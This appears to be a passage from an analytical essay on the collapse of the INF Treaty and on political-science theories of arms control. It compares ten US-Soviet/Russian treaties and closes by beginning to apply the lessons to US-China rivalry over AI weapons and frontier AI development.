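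The trick helps explain why the United States was slow to accuse Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* says that press reports date the first suspicious activity to 2008. The Obama administration began to mention its concerns to Congress in late 2011, raised them with Moscow in 2013 and announced a violation only in July 2014. FAS's *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested that year that American analysts had either disagreed about the missile's range or had not seen a long flight until about 2012. Coats's later account suggests that analysts also had to show that the same missile had made both kinds of flight. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) gives this as part of the reason Washington had published no decisive evidence.

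Russia denied the accusation. Coats said that Russia had repeatedly asked for more information, apparently to learn how the Americans had found out, and had acknowledged the missile only after the United States published its name in late 2017. Russian officials then said that the 9M729 was an improved version of a legal missile and had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017. But a cruise missile's range under the treaty depended on how much fuel it could carry, so the test did not show that the missile was legal unless the Americans could check its fuel capacity.

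The United States never published its flight data, so outsiders had to take much of its accusation on trust. The war in Ukraine produced better evidence. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August, and that one missile had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine has an interest in making this claim, but if the distance is right, Russia's account of the missile's range was false.

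Why would Russia cheat instead of leaving, as Baluyevsky had threatened? Let d be the chance that the other side discovers the cheating and abandons the ban. A country that complies keeps H, its gain from the absence of the rival's missiles. If it withdraws openly, it has only V, the worth of its own. If it cheats, it has V for certain and H as long as the rival stays bound, so cheating is worth

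V + (1 − d) × H.

This always beats open withdrawal while d is below 1, and it beats compliance if

V > d × H.

With V = 3 and H = 5, cheating is worthwhile only if d, the chance of discovery, is below 0.6. With V = 7, it is worthwhile even if discovery is certain. This calculation leaves out sanctions and damage to a country's reputation, which may explain why Russia took such care over the tests. That care also fits Coats's view that Moscow still wanted the treaty to constrain the United States while Russia built its own force.

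### Counter-charges and withdrawal

Russia also accused the United States of violations. The most serious accusation concerned the Mk-41, a launcher that American warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles and several other kinds of missile. The United States had installed Mk-41s on land at a missile defence site in Romania and planned to do the same in Poland. Moscow argued that the treaty banned these launchers because they could fire Tomahawks at Russia. It also objected to the target missiles that the United States uses to test its missile defences, and to armed drones, which, like cruise missiles, fly without a pilot and stay up by aerodynamic lift.

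American officials rejected all three charges. The drone complaint relied on treaty wording written for missiles, which, unlike drones, normally don't return. The complaint about the Mk-41 launchers in Romania was stronger. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after leaving the treaty, the United States test-fired a Tomahawk from the ground, and the US Army later built a mobile Tomahawk launcher from a variant of the Mk-41. This doesn't prove that the launchers in Romania could have fired a Tomahawk, but Russian planners had some reason to ask whether they could.

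The Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without resolving anything. Russia had begun to deploy the 9M729 missile, apparently in December 2016. At a last meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the missile and demonstrate its short range if the Americans would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not be converted. Washington insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting infrastructure. Under the treaty, a missile type that had once shown a banned range was illegal, whatever its owner demonstrated later. A week later the Russians showed foreign officers the canister of a 9M729. NATO governments stayed away, and American officials said that seeing the canister did not establish how far the missile flew.

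President Donald Trump had already announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, citing both the Russian violation and China's missiles. His national security adviser, John Bolton, called the treaty a relic of the Cold War. Both countries suspended their participation in February 2019, and the withdrawal took effect on 2 August. Most NATO allies supported it but said they did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe.

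James Mattis, Trump's first secretary of defense, had told the Senate in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", but by October 2018 he was calling the situation "untenable". Coats thought the missiles gave Russia a cheap way to strike NATO targets without using up its strategic weapons or sea-launched cruise missiles, which would lower k in the formula. Mattis's 2017 assessment and Coats's may both be right, because the 9M729 could save Russia money and scarce missiles while adding few targets that it could not already destroy.

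### The moratorium

After the withdrawal, Putin promised not to deploy INF missiles in any region until American ones arrived there, and invited NATO to do the same. NATO refused because Russia had already deployed the 9M729, which Moscow still said was legal. In October 2020 Putin offered inspections to show that Russia had no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, in exchange for inspections of the missile defence sites in Romania and Poland.

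A Russian draft of December 2021, described in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang 2025), went further. It would have barred both countries from stationing the missiles abroad, or at home within reach of the other's territory. Such missiles could not reach the United States from most of Russia, so Moscow could have kept a force aimed at Europe, China or Japan while American missiles stayed out of Europe and Asia. The Soviet proposals of 1983 would similarly have left SS-20s facing a NATO with no equivalent missiles. Washington said in January 2022 that it was willing to discuss limits, but broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

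On 4 August 2025 the Foreign Ministry declared that it no longer considered Russia bound by the moratorium. TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment* quotes the ministry's claim of a "de facto deployment" of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. The ministry pointed in particular to American plans for Germany, according to the Free Press Journal's *Russia Ends Moratorium On Nuclear Missiles Amid Rising Tensions with US* (2025). Komersant Ukrainian's *The Russian Foreign Ministry explains why Russia lifted the moratorium* (2025) reports that Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said the aim was to "cool down overheated heads" in NATO capitals.

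Russia had already fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and three days before the announcement Putin said that the missile was in serial production.

### What each side has deployed

Like the SS-20, the Oreshnik seems to be a cut-down intercontinental missile. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) describes it as probably the first two stages of the Yars, which Russia still deploys. It can carry up to six warheads and probably has a range of about 3,500 kilometres. Lewis and two colleagues used satellite images to identify its likely base in Belarus, a former airfield five kilometres from the Russian border.

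President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus said in December 2025 that Russia's Oreshnik missile had arrived in his country. In September 2026 the head of Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian brigade equipped with Oreshniks was there, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*. The newspaper reports three Oreshnik attacks on Ukraine, which did little damage. Basing the missile in Belarus adds only five kilometres to its reach of 3,500, too little to be useful, and *Zelenskyj varuje*, on the Czech site Volný, concludes that the move is political. The base looks big enough for two or three launchers, and nobody has publicly confirmed that complete missiles are there.

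The main American system is the Typhon, a truck-drawn launcher for Tomahawks and for the shorter-range SM-6. The army flew one to the Philippines in April 2024 and later took the system to Japan and Australia. In July 2025, the army deployed Dark Eagle, a hypersonic missile, abroad for the first time, in Australia.

In Europe, American launchers have appeared only for exercises. The navy took the Mk-70, a launcher in a shipping container, to the Danish island of Bornholm in 2023, and the marines took what looks like one to Norway in late August 2026. The Russian newspaper Kommersant judged the Norwegian deployment temporary, not the start of a permanent base, in *США доставили в Норвегию новую пусковую установку для защиты от России* ("The US has delivered a new launcher to Norway for defence against Russia"). Maria Zakharova, the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, said that Russian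 strategic forces were planning strikes on such sites in case of war, according to Sputnik International's *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026).

Germany was supposed to receive Typhons in 2026 under a July 2024 agreement. In May 2026, Washington cancelled the battalion's move as part of a wider cut in army deployments to Europe, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Europe Typhon battery fired first Tomahawk on Sept. 28* (2026). The battery intended for Europe fired its first Tomahawk in California that September. The German government now wants to buy its own Typhons and Tomahawks, but according to Volný's *Tomahawk teď jezdí po silnici*, it has not said how many it would buy, when, or where they would be based.

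| | INF-range missiles | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 9M729: four battalions by 2019, possibly five now | Russia; used against Ukraine |
| Russia | Oreshnik: number unknown | Russia and Belarus; used against Ukraine |
| United States | Typhon: four batteries | United States; sent to the Philippines, Japan and Australia |
| United States | Dark Eagle | United States; sent to Australia |

New talks look possible, but not soon. According to Sputnik Türkiye's *Batı basını* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that European officials were ready to talk with Russia about limits on some missile deployments. The American government wants China to take part, which Zakharova has called unrealistic, as Fakti.bg's *Moscow Speaks* reported. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

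### Which explanation fits the dates

| Explanation | What it predicts about timing |
|---|---|
| Rising value | trouble starts as conventional missiles become accurate, on the side that needs them most |
| China and others outside the ban | each side turns against the ban as its own neighbours or rivals build such missiles |
| End of inspection | secret work starts soon after May 2001 |
| Worsening relations | the ban holds while relations are tolerable and fails after they break down |
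| Rigid terms | one side asks for changes and is refused, then disputes multiply over unforeseen weapons |

Worsening relations between Washington and Moscow explain why the ban ended better than they explain why Russia began violating it. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, at least six years after testing began, and the two governments signed New START in 2010, while the secret programme was under way. Even if Moscow had turned against the West by 2007, Ivanov had raised withdrawal from the treaty by early 2005. After 2014 neither government would take the other's word about a missile or a launcher, and they could no longer resolve a dispute that the commission might once have settled. Rose called the violation a symptom of a larger political problem, which describes the 2010s better than 2005.

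The end of inspections in 2001 is a weaker explanation for the 9M729 than the timing suggests. Work on the missile began within a few years, but inspectors confined to declared sites, with no access to cruise missile factories, would probably not have found it. American intelligence noticed the tests without inspections. The two sides did lose a routine way to examine a disputed missile together, and by 2019 they were arguing about who would attend the display of a canister.

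The treaty's terms were rigid in both what they covered and whom they bound. The launcher rules produced odd results. Moscow pointed out in 2025 that every HIMARS, a common rocket launcher, would have been illegal under the treaty because the United States had test-fired a new missile from one to a range of more than 500 kilometres. Looser wording would not have saved the ban, because Russia used one of the treaty's few exceptions to hide its missile programme. A version that allowed conventional missiles might have suited Russia better, but its 9M729 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and inspectors would have had trouble telling which was inside.

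China's absence from the treaty explains the American decision to withdraw better than the Russian decision to violate it. Officials under Obama had also worried about Chinese missiles, but they stayed in the treaty and said that it served American interests, so the Chinese build-up alone was not enough. The Russian violation gave Washington a second reason to leave and allowed it to blame Moscow. The US Army then sent its first Typhon missile launchers to Asia. Russia also complained that the treaty bound it but not its neighbours, and Dan Blumenthal of the American Enterprise Institute argued in 2011 that Russia's real problem with the treaty was China. But in 2019 a German newspaper reported that the four 9M729 battalions were on the lower Volga, near Yekaterinburg, in the North Caucasus and north-east of Moscow, with none in the Far East.

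The missiles' rising military value fits more of the dates than any other explanation for the ban's end. Russia, which had more neighbours within range and less sea power to use instead, wanted to leave first. The United States followed once China's DF-26 missile had made its bases in the western Pacific less safe. Both countries returned to this class of weapon with missiles capable of conventional strikes, the role for which they had the poorest substitutes. This supports the weak form of the low-value thesis, that countries are more likely to agree to ban weapons that have little value to them.

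The evidence gives only limited support to the idea that these missiles had become indispensable. Four or five Russian battalions with four launchers each come to 16 or 20 launchers, and four American Typhon batteries also come to 16. In 1987 the United States had 108 Pershing II launchers in Europe alone, and the Soviet Union had 405 SS-20s deployed. If the missiles had become indispensable, the two countries should have built more of them in seven years without a ban, although money and slow production may explain part of the gap. The United States also kept to the ban for five years after accusing Russia of breaking it.

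## What other agreements and theories of arms control add

The timing of the INF ban's collapse fits the missiles' rising military value, but one treaty cannot show how often a weapon's value decides whether rivals limit it. Washington and Moscow signed many other agreements, in periods of both good and bad relations, covering weapons that ranged from highly prized to hardly wanted. Political scientists have used this record to build theories about when enemies limit their arms, and several treat the INF Treaty as a leading example.

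### Ten treaties side by side

The United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, were the main parties to all ten treaties in this table. Military value here means marginal value.

| Treaty and year of signing | What it limits | Military value | Relations | Inspection of military sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space, 1967 | nuclear weapons in orbit | small; neither side had any there | tense, with war in Vietnam | none |
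| Seabed, 1971 | nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | small; submarines did the job better | détente beginning | none; watching from outside |
| Biological Weapons, 1972 | all biological weapons | small to Washington, larger to Moscow | détente | none |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM), 1972 | missile defences | disputed | détente | none; satellites |
| SALT I, 1972 | launchers for long-range missiles | very large, but neither side had to cut much | détente | none; satellites |
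| INF, 1987 | ground-launched missiles, 500 to 5,500 km | small for most purposes, with exceptions | hostile, with early signs of improvement | yes |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), 1990 | tanks, artillery, combat aircraft | large | thaw | yes |
| START I, 1991 | long-range nuclear weapons | very large, but each side kept thousands | thaw | yes |
| Chemical Weapons, 1993 | all chemical weapons | moderate | friendly | yes, by an international body |
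| New START, 2010 (expired February 2026) | long-range nuclear weapons | very large, but each side could deploy 1,550 warheads | fair | yes |

None of the five treaties from 1967 to 1972 let foreign inspectors onto a military site in either country, and all five from 1987 onwards did. Sorting these treaties by value and by relations shows which combinations have occurred. An asterisk marks a treaty with inspections.

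| Relations at signing | Small value | Middling or disputed value | Large value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile or tense | Outer Space | INF* | none |
| Détente | Seabed, Biological Weapons | ABM | SALT I |
| Thaw, friendly or fair | none | Chemical Weapons* | CFE*, START I*, New START* |

The empty cell at the top right matters most for the argument over the INF Treaty. No hostile rivals on this list limited a weapon of large marginal value. The INF Treaty comes closest, but its place is open to reasonable dispute. Anyone who gives great weight to the Pershing II's speed or the SS-20's role in Asia would move it one cell to the right, and anyone who dates the thaw from Gorbachev's arrival would move it down. Biological weapons are also hard to place, because the United States had renounced them before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, while the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret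 programme after signing.

Two agreements outside the list come close to filling the empty cell. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because Moscow and Washington could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and both continued testing underground. In 2015 Iran, which had no diplomatic relations with the United States, accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection of its civilian nuclear sites in return for relief from sanctions. Iran was giving up a quicker route to a weapon it did not yet have, and the United States left the deal in 2018. Still, the case suggests that countries can agree to deep inspection without being friendly if the benefits are large enough.

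### What the cluster after 1987 suggests

The five inspected treaties are the latest five of the ten on the list, and four of them date from the five years between December 1987 and January 1993. If five of the ten were picked at random, the chance of getting exactly the latest five would be 1 in 252. But the treaties were not independent of one another, and one change of policy in Moscow could explain nearly the whole cluster. Gorbachev's government negotiated the INF, CFE and START I treaties and did much of the bargaining on chemical weapons. New START borrowed from START I, whose inspectors had kept watching the gate at Votkinsk.

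Moscow accepted foreign inspectors at Stockholm in 1986 and in the INF Treaty in 1987, before relations had improved much. This also counts against a simple version of the thaw reading, in which good relations come before inspections. The thaw then made it possible to apply the same methods to tanks and intercontinental missiles, which mattered more.

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to measure the depth of inspection in 31 agreements. Their score, from 0 to 100, combines six weighted features, including the number of checks, how far inspectors can go and whether a visit needs the host's consent. START I scores 59, New START 57, the INF Treaty 54 and the Iran nuclear deal 49, against 19 for the Biological Weapons Convention and 14 for the Seabed Treaty. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions. The team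 attributes the high scores mainly to symmetry, since two powers of similar strength could each demand the same access. The researchers chose the weights themselves and did the work at a two-day event in April 2026, so the exact figures are not very reliable. However, the gap between the 50s and the teens is too large to depend much on the weights.

Larger counts of agreements exist, but they offer limited evidence about tense and calm periods. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* finds about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year. Its definition is broad and includes terms that victors impose on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, also came out of the April event. It examines 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and finds that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Countries made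 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

The 1990s figure fits the thaw reading better than the 2000s figure does. Relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly good in the early 2000s, yet the Moscow Treaty, which George W. Bush and Putin signed in 2002, contained no inspections. It cut each side's deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. The treaty could do without inspections partly because START I's inspectors were still at work. The two governments also had less reason to fear each other than in 1987, and governments that do not fear each other seldom want to pay for inspectors. Inspection may therefore be most likely when relations are between open enmity and friendship, because states are then suspicious enough to want it and willing to allow it.

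The 2026 study concludes instead that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. It sorts agreements by decade and does not rate how hostile the parties were, so its numbers cannot separate the effect of trust from the effects of everything else that changed around 1990. It also lists SALT among the treaties that built up independent inspection, although SALT relied on satellites.

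A proper test of whether tension makes agreement more likely would also need to count the times rivals could have agreed but did not. For example, if rivals reached 5 agreements in 50 tense years and 4 in 10 calm years, the tense years would have more agreements in total, but the yearly rate would be four times as high in the calm ones.

### How much can an inspected state afford to show?

The most developed theory of why arms control agreements are rare concerns inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) starts from the fact that an arms race is expensive and usually leaves one side somewhat stronger than the other. The two sides could save the money by agreeing to that outcome at the start. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. But a government can prove it is honest by allowing inspections, so Coe and Vaynman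 ask why governments don't allow them.

Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that wants to prevent it. In each period the worried state either does something costly, such as attacking or building its own weapons, or offers a division of whatever the two are disputing. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides whether to spend money on arming in secret. If the effort succeeds within the period, everyone learns of the new weapon and its owner can demand better terms. If it fails, the worried state may still detect the attempt, and inspectors make detection more likely.

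Let s be the chance that a period's secret effort succeeds, N what the new weapon would then be worth to its owner, and e the cost of the effort. The temptation to cheat is s × N − e. Let R be what the two sides together save by having a deal, and d the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The worried state can promise the other at most R as a reward for good behaviour, and it withdraws the reward if it detects an attempt or sees a finished weapon. Leaving out the discount that states apply to future gains, the deal can deter cheating if

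[s + d × (1 − s)] × R ≥ s × N − e.

As an invented example, let s = 0.1, N = 50, e = 2 and R = 10. The temptation is 0.1 × 50 − 2 = 3. The chance of losing the reward must then be at least 0.3, which requires d to be at least 0.22. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. If satellites alone can meet it, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal.

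If satellites are not good enough, the state that might arm has to open up, and this creates a danger for it. Inspectors who check for a banned missile may also learn where the air defences are weak. Let x be what the inspecting state would gain in a war or an arms race from such knowledge. Of the 10 that the deal saves, 3 must go to the inspected state, or it would do better to expel the inspectors and arm openly. That leaves at most 7 for the inspecting state, which will break the deal if x is larger than this. The security requirement is therefore

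x ≤ R − (s × N − e) = 7.

Whether a deal is possible depends on how fast x rises with d. If each 10 percentage points of detection reveal secrets worth 1, the necessary 22 points cost the inspected state only 2.2, and any level of inspection from 22 to 70 per cent will do. If each 10 points reveal secrets worth 4, the necessary inspections leak 8.9, and no level satisfies both states. (This simplifies the model a little, since inspections also change how well each side would fare in the conflict that serves as punishment.)

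It follows that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however hostile the two states were. The worried state would see any cheating at once and be no worse off than without the deal, so it would not need to trust the other. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends on how large the weapon is, whether it looks like something permitted, what else is in the same buildings, and how secretive the inspected state is in general.

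### The model and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman compare several negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch under construction for years, but made no deal on armies or air forces. France insisted on inspections of armies and air forces, and Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how few arms Britain had. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service, although it had ended its weapons programmes by 1996. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, so he had reason to think that inspections could lead to his death.

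American officials recognised the problem with Moscow early. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA described learning as much as possible about Soviet arms and protecting American secrets as "largely contradictory" aims, according to Coe and Vaynman. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, with inspections on the ground. Moscow refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors just as much. Eight years later the two countries agreed SALT I without on-site inspections, because American satellites could now count silos and submarines. The satellites could not count the missiles themselves, so the treaty limited launchers. The two cases support the theory, because the quality of outside monitoring, one of the factors it treats as important, had plainly changed between them.

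The Biological Weapons Convention is harder for Coe and Vaynman's model to explain. A laboratory is far harder to watch from space than a silo, so the model predicts no deal, yet the two countries signed one. Coe and Vaynman can reply that, in their terms, a deal exists only if the parties refrain from arming, and the Soviet Union armed anyway. That is fair, but it means the theory is better at predicting whether an agreement will work than whether governments will sign it.

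They argue that the first round of INF talks failed because both sides thought inspections were too dangerous, and that the second succeeded because both changed their minds. In August 1986 Soviet leaders debated whether to let foreign inspectors examine conventional forces in Europe. Marshal Akhromeyev objected that visitors would "see all that shame", meaning the disorder in Soviet divisions, but the politicians overruled him. Shevardnadze later wrote that the resistance was mostly an effort "to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Gorbachev's circle concluded that inspectors would embarrass the generals without changing the balance of power.

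On the American side, the CIA at one point advised doing without on-site inspections. Officials nicknamed the demand for access anywhere "Fruit Loops", because it would have entitled Soviet officers to visit the Kellogg's plant that made the cereal. In late 1983 the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor a factory's gate, and by 1986 Sandia was building a site to test them. The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk was meant to raise d while keeping x low. In 1990 a railcar spent nine days in the American compound, which suggests that the Soviet side still took x seriously.

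This explains the treaty's form convincingly. The limits on where inspectors could go and what they could look at all reduced the chance of detecting violations in order to protect secrets.

The model is weaker at explaining why the treaty came when it did. Coe and Vaynman place the American demand for access to any site in the first round of bargaining, but Washington presented that plan only in March 1987. In 1983 the two sides were still divided over which missiles to allow and which to count, and they never got far enough to argue seriously about inspectors. The missiles had not become easier to inspect by 1987. Mostly, Soviet leaders had come to value secrecy less, as a result of Gorbachev's wider change of policy. Relations between the two countries could enter the model here, because a government that thinks an attack unlikely has less to fear from what inspectors see. The model shows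 how the Soviet view of secrecy affected the bargain, but doesn't explain why that view changed.

### A new leader nobody can read

Vaynman argues in her book that political upheaval inside a country, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, makes arms control agreements more likely because it leaves rivals unsure what the country now wants. Most scholars, by contrast, treat uncertainty as a cause of war.

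She describes two routes to a written agreement. In the first, which she calls hedging, governments that already expect restraint from each other may do without a written agreement until one of them becomes less predictable. They then write one down and add some light reporting. In the second, which she calls risking, governments that expect the worst of each other sign nothing until an upheaval gives one of them some hope that the other has changed. That government may then risk an agreement, but only with strict inspections. The INF Treaty would be a case of risking.

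Made-up numbers show how the second route works. Suppose a deal is worth 10 with an honest rival. With a cheat it costs 20 if there are no inspections and 4 if there are, and the inspections themselves cost 1. A government that thinks its rival 90 per cent likely to cheat expects, with inspections,

0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 4 − 1 = −3.6

and refuses. If a new leader brings the figure down to 60 per cent, it expects

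0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 0.6

and may sign, although it still thinks cheating more likely than honesty. Without inspections it would expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8, so the deal depends on them.

This is close to how many American officials saw Gorbachev in 1987. Vaynman opens the book in a Miami hotel on 10 September 1987, where Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate and how much verification to ask for. She writes of the doubts on both sides, "The doubts likely enabled it." Soviet officials were watching American politics too. In a December 1986 assessment, they noted Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran scandal and his party's midterm losses, much as Yakovlev did in his memorandum two months later.

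By 10 September the two governments had agreed on nearly all the main terms, and Washington had already dropped its demand for access to any site. The hotel meeting therefore shows how doubt shaped the final rules, but not that doubt made a treaty possible.

The Soviet Union also changed leaders three times between November 1982 and March 1985. The first two successions, Andropov's and Chernenko's, gave Washington some reason to revise its view of Moscow, but no agreement followed either. Vaynman claims only that upheaval helps on average, so these two cases do not refute her. But they suggest that what changed mattered more here than the uncertainty the change created. Her theory explains why Washington could sign a treaty with Gorbachev while distrusting him, but it does much less to explain why he conceded so much.

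### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray, who thought that the INF missiles had hidden a disagreement within NATO, doubted that arms control could ever do what its supporters hoped. According to the catalogue site LibraryCat, his book *House of Cards* (1992) describes an "Arms Control Paradox": the more states want to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their arms. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, recalls Gray saying that arms control "works best when needed least". The United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain or France but doesn't need one. It could use one with Russia or China, but Trachtenberg argues that its aims are incompatible with theirs.

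The reasoning is that countries arm because they have a quarrel, so a treaty that leaves the quarrel alone will either fail or limit nothing important, and that they disarm anyway when the quarrel fades. Keith Payne's foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) quotes another of Gray's lines, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" Dodge adds that negotiating does not by itself improve relations, and that Moscow greatly increased its strategic warheads after the agreements of 1972. Payne, Dodge and Trachtenberg all write for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that is strongly sceptical of arms control.

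Several cases fit the paradox. The best is probably the Moscow Treaty of 2002, in which two governments on good terms agreed to cuts that both were already planning. The treaties on space and the seabed kept weapons out of places where nobody much wanted to put them. Dodge's example, SALT I in 1972, is less clear. It limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides exploited that gap by adding warheads. Coe and Vaynman's account of the satellites explains why the agreement was so narrow.

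The INF Treaty is harder to fit with Gray's argument. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) dispute the idea that arms control has to wait for good relations, and the treaty is their main example of a deal between two tense rivals. They also point out that Washington negotiated even though the Soviet Union was violating the ABM Treaty at the time with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. In their view, states don't need to trust each other, only to believe that the other side gains something from the deal. The treaty was also useful in 1987, because each side still had missiles in Europe that could reach the other's forces or allies within minutes.

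A defender of Gray can answer that Soviet aims had softened by then, so the hostility that mattered most had already eased. This answer has some merit, but if the only evidence of softening is that Moscow was willing to sign, the paradox becomes true by definition and no treaty could contradict it. Other evidence, such as Sakharov's release and the private promise to leave Afghanistan, supports the narrower claim that one of the two rivals had changed its aims.

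The narrower claim removes much of the paradox. If Moscow had changed and Washington could not yet tell, a treaty with inspectors was possible, and it was badly needed because it gave Washington a way to find out. Gray treats hostility as mutual and visible to both sides, but neither was true in 1987.

Dodge's point about negotiating holds up better. The talks of 1981 to 1983 did not improve relations, and the signed treaty helped only because it contained a real bargain that both sides then carried out. The end of the treaty also at least partly supports Gray's argument, because neither government would make the effort to save it once they were enemies again.

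Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies three purposes, disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival, and argues that successful agreements have usually served more than one. His example is the ABM Treaty. Gray's critics sometimes reply as though reducing the danger of war were the only purpose. The INF Treaty fits Maurer's pattern. Reagan could call it disarmament, strategists could point to the removal of missiles that gave little warning, and American senators could note that the Soviets destroyed a thousand more missiles than the Americans did. Gorbachev could tell his colleagues that the Pershings were gone. A hostile government may sign for advantage alone, a motive that Gray's paradox does not rule out.

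### Depth and punishment

The idea of a deep agreement comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars who had found that states generally keep their treaties without much threat of punishment. These scholars attributed most breaches to vague wording or lack of capacity, and saw help and discussion as the remedy.

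Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with their treaties, but dispute the conclusions drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts in rehearsal time have harmed the district's orchestra. She counts the wrong notes at its concerts and at those of a better-funded district, and finds equally few. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may simply have switched to easier music. States also choose what to commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to be broken. A good record of compliance may therefore mean only that the treaties require little. To judge a treaty, one has to know its depth, or how much it changes what states do.

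One model of what it takes to sustain a deep agreement has two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Each gains if both cut, and each gains more if only the other cuts. A government that cheats faces retaliation. With an interest rate of 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a cut of 5 per cent. No threat, even of permanent retaliation, can support a cut deeper than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts deepen.

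By this definition the INF Treaty was deep within its own class of weapons, since both governments were still investing in the missiles when they agreed to eliminate them all. It was much shallower measured against whole arsenals, since the missiles carried 3 or 4 per cent of the warheads. SALT I covered weapons that mattered far more but required less change. People who call the INF Treaty a great achievement and people who call it a small one often agree on the facts but measure the cuts against different totals.

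The theory fits the treaty's later years well. A ban is the deepest possible cut, so it should need a strong threat of retaliation, and the American threat was weak. To retaliate in kind, Washington had to build new missiles and find countries willing to host them. Sixteen years passed between the first suspicious Russian activity, which press reports date to 2008, and the arrival of an American launcher in an allied country, leaving a violator a long time to benefit. The ban held in the 1990s under the same weak threat, presumably because Russia was then less tempted to cheat.

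This theory doesn't require rivals to be on good terms. A deep agreement can last between enemies if cheaters stand to lose enough, and without that threat it can fail even between friends. Supporters of the thaw reading therefore also have to argue that good relations reduce the temptation to cheat. They probably do, but a thaw also makes the missiles less valuable, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

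### What signed treaties leave out

All ten treaties in this comparison are agreements that governments managed to sign. Understanding what makes agreement possible also requires looking at attempts that failed, such as the freeze proposed in 1964, the ban on underground tests that the two sides could not settle in 1963, the first INF talks, and the larger bargain attempted at Reykjavik. Coe and Vaynman do this more carefully than most, by pairing a failure with a later success on a similar subject. Their INF pair is weaker than their SALT pair because too much else changed between 1983 and 1987, including who led the Soviet Union and whether the American missiles had arrived.

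Intermediate-range missiles were also the one subject on which Gorbachev's 1986 plan overlapped with an existing American offer. The disputes over long-range missiles, space defences and nuclear tests stayed open. The INF Treaty is therefore a biased example of arms control between enemies, because it covers the subject on which these two found it easiest to agree.

The theorists also knew how the INF Treaty turned out. Vaynman opens her book with it, and it is the one superpower agreement with inspectors that Coe and Vaynman examine closely. A theory developed with the treaty in mind will usually fit it, so the fit adds little support. Cases from outside the Cold War are a better test, and the Iranian deal is the most useful because the parties were hostile and the inspections were thorough. It came two years after Iran elected a new president, as Vaynman would expect. It also confined regular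 inspection largely to civilian sites, where Coe and Vaynman say it posed little danger to Iran's other secrets. The deal lasted less than three years before the United States withdrew.

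## What the treaty suggests for rivalry over AI

The United States and China lead the world in AI, and nobody knows whether they will ever agree to limit it. Their rivalry is therefore a fairer test of ideas about arms control than the Cold War cases, whose outcomes the theorists already knew. A treaty on AI might limit at least two things. One is AI weapons, meaning military systems that use AI to find targets, choose them or advise commanders. The other is frontier AI development, the building of the most capable general-purpose models. Private companies do most of this work, so limits on it would bind firms with mostly civilian customers, whereas limits on AI weapons would bind armies.

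### Which AI capabilities resemble the missiles

The INF missiles were useful to their owners, but other weapons could do most of the same jobs, and Moscow feared the Pershing II more than Washington needed it. An AI capability that was similarly replaceable for its owner and frightening to its rival would be a good candidate for a ban, because each side would gain more from the other giving it up (H) than its own was worth (V).

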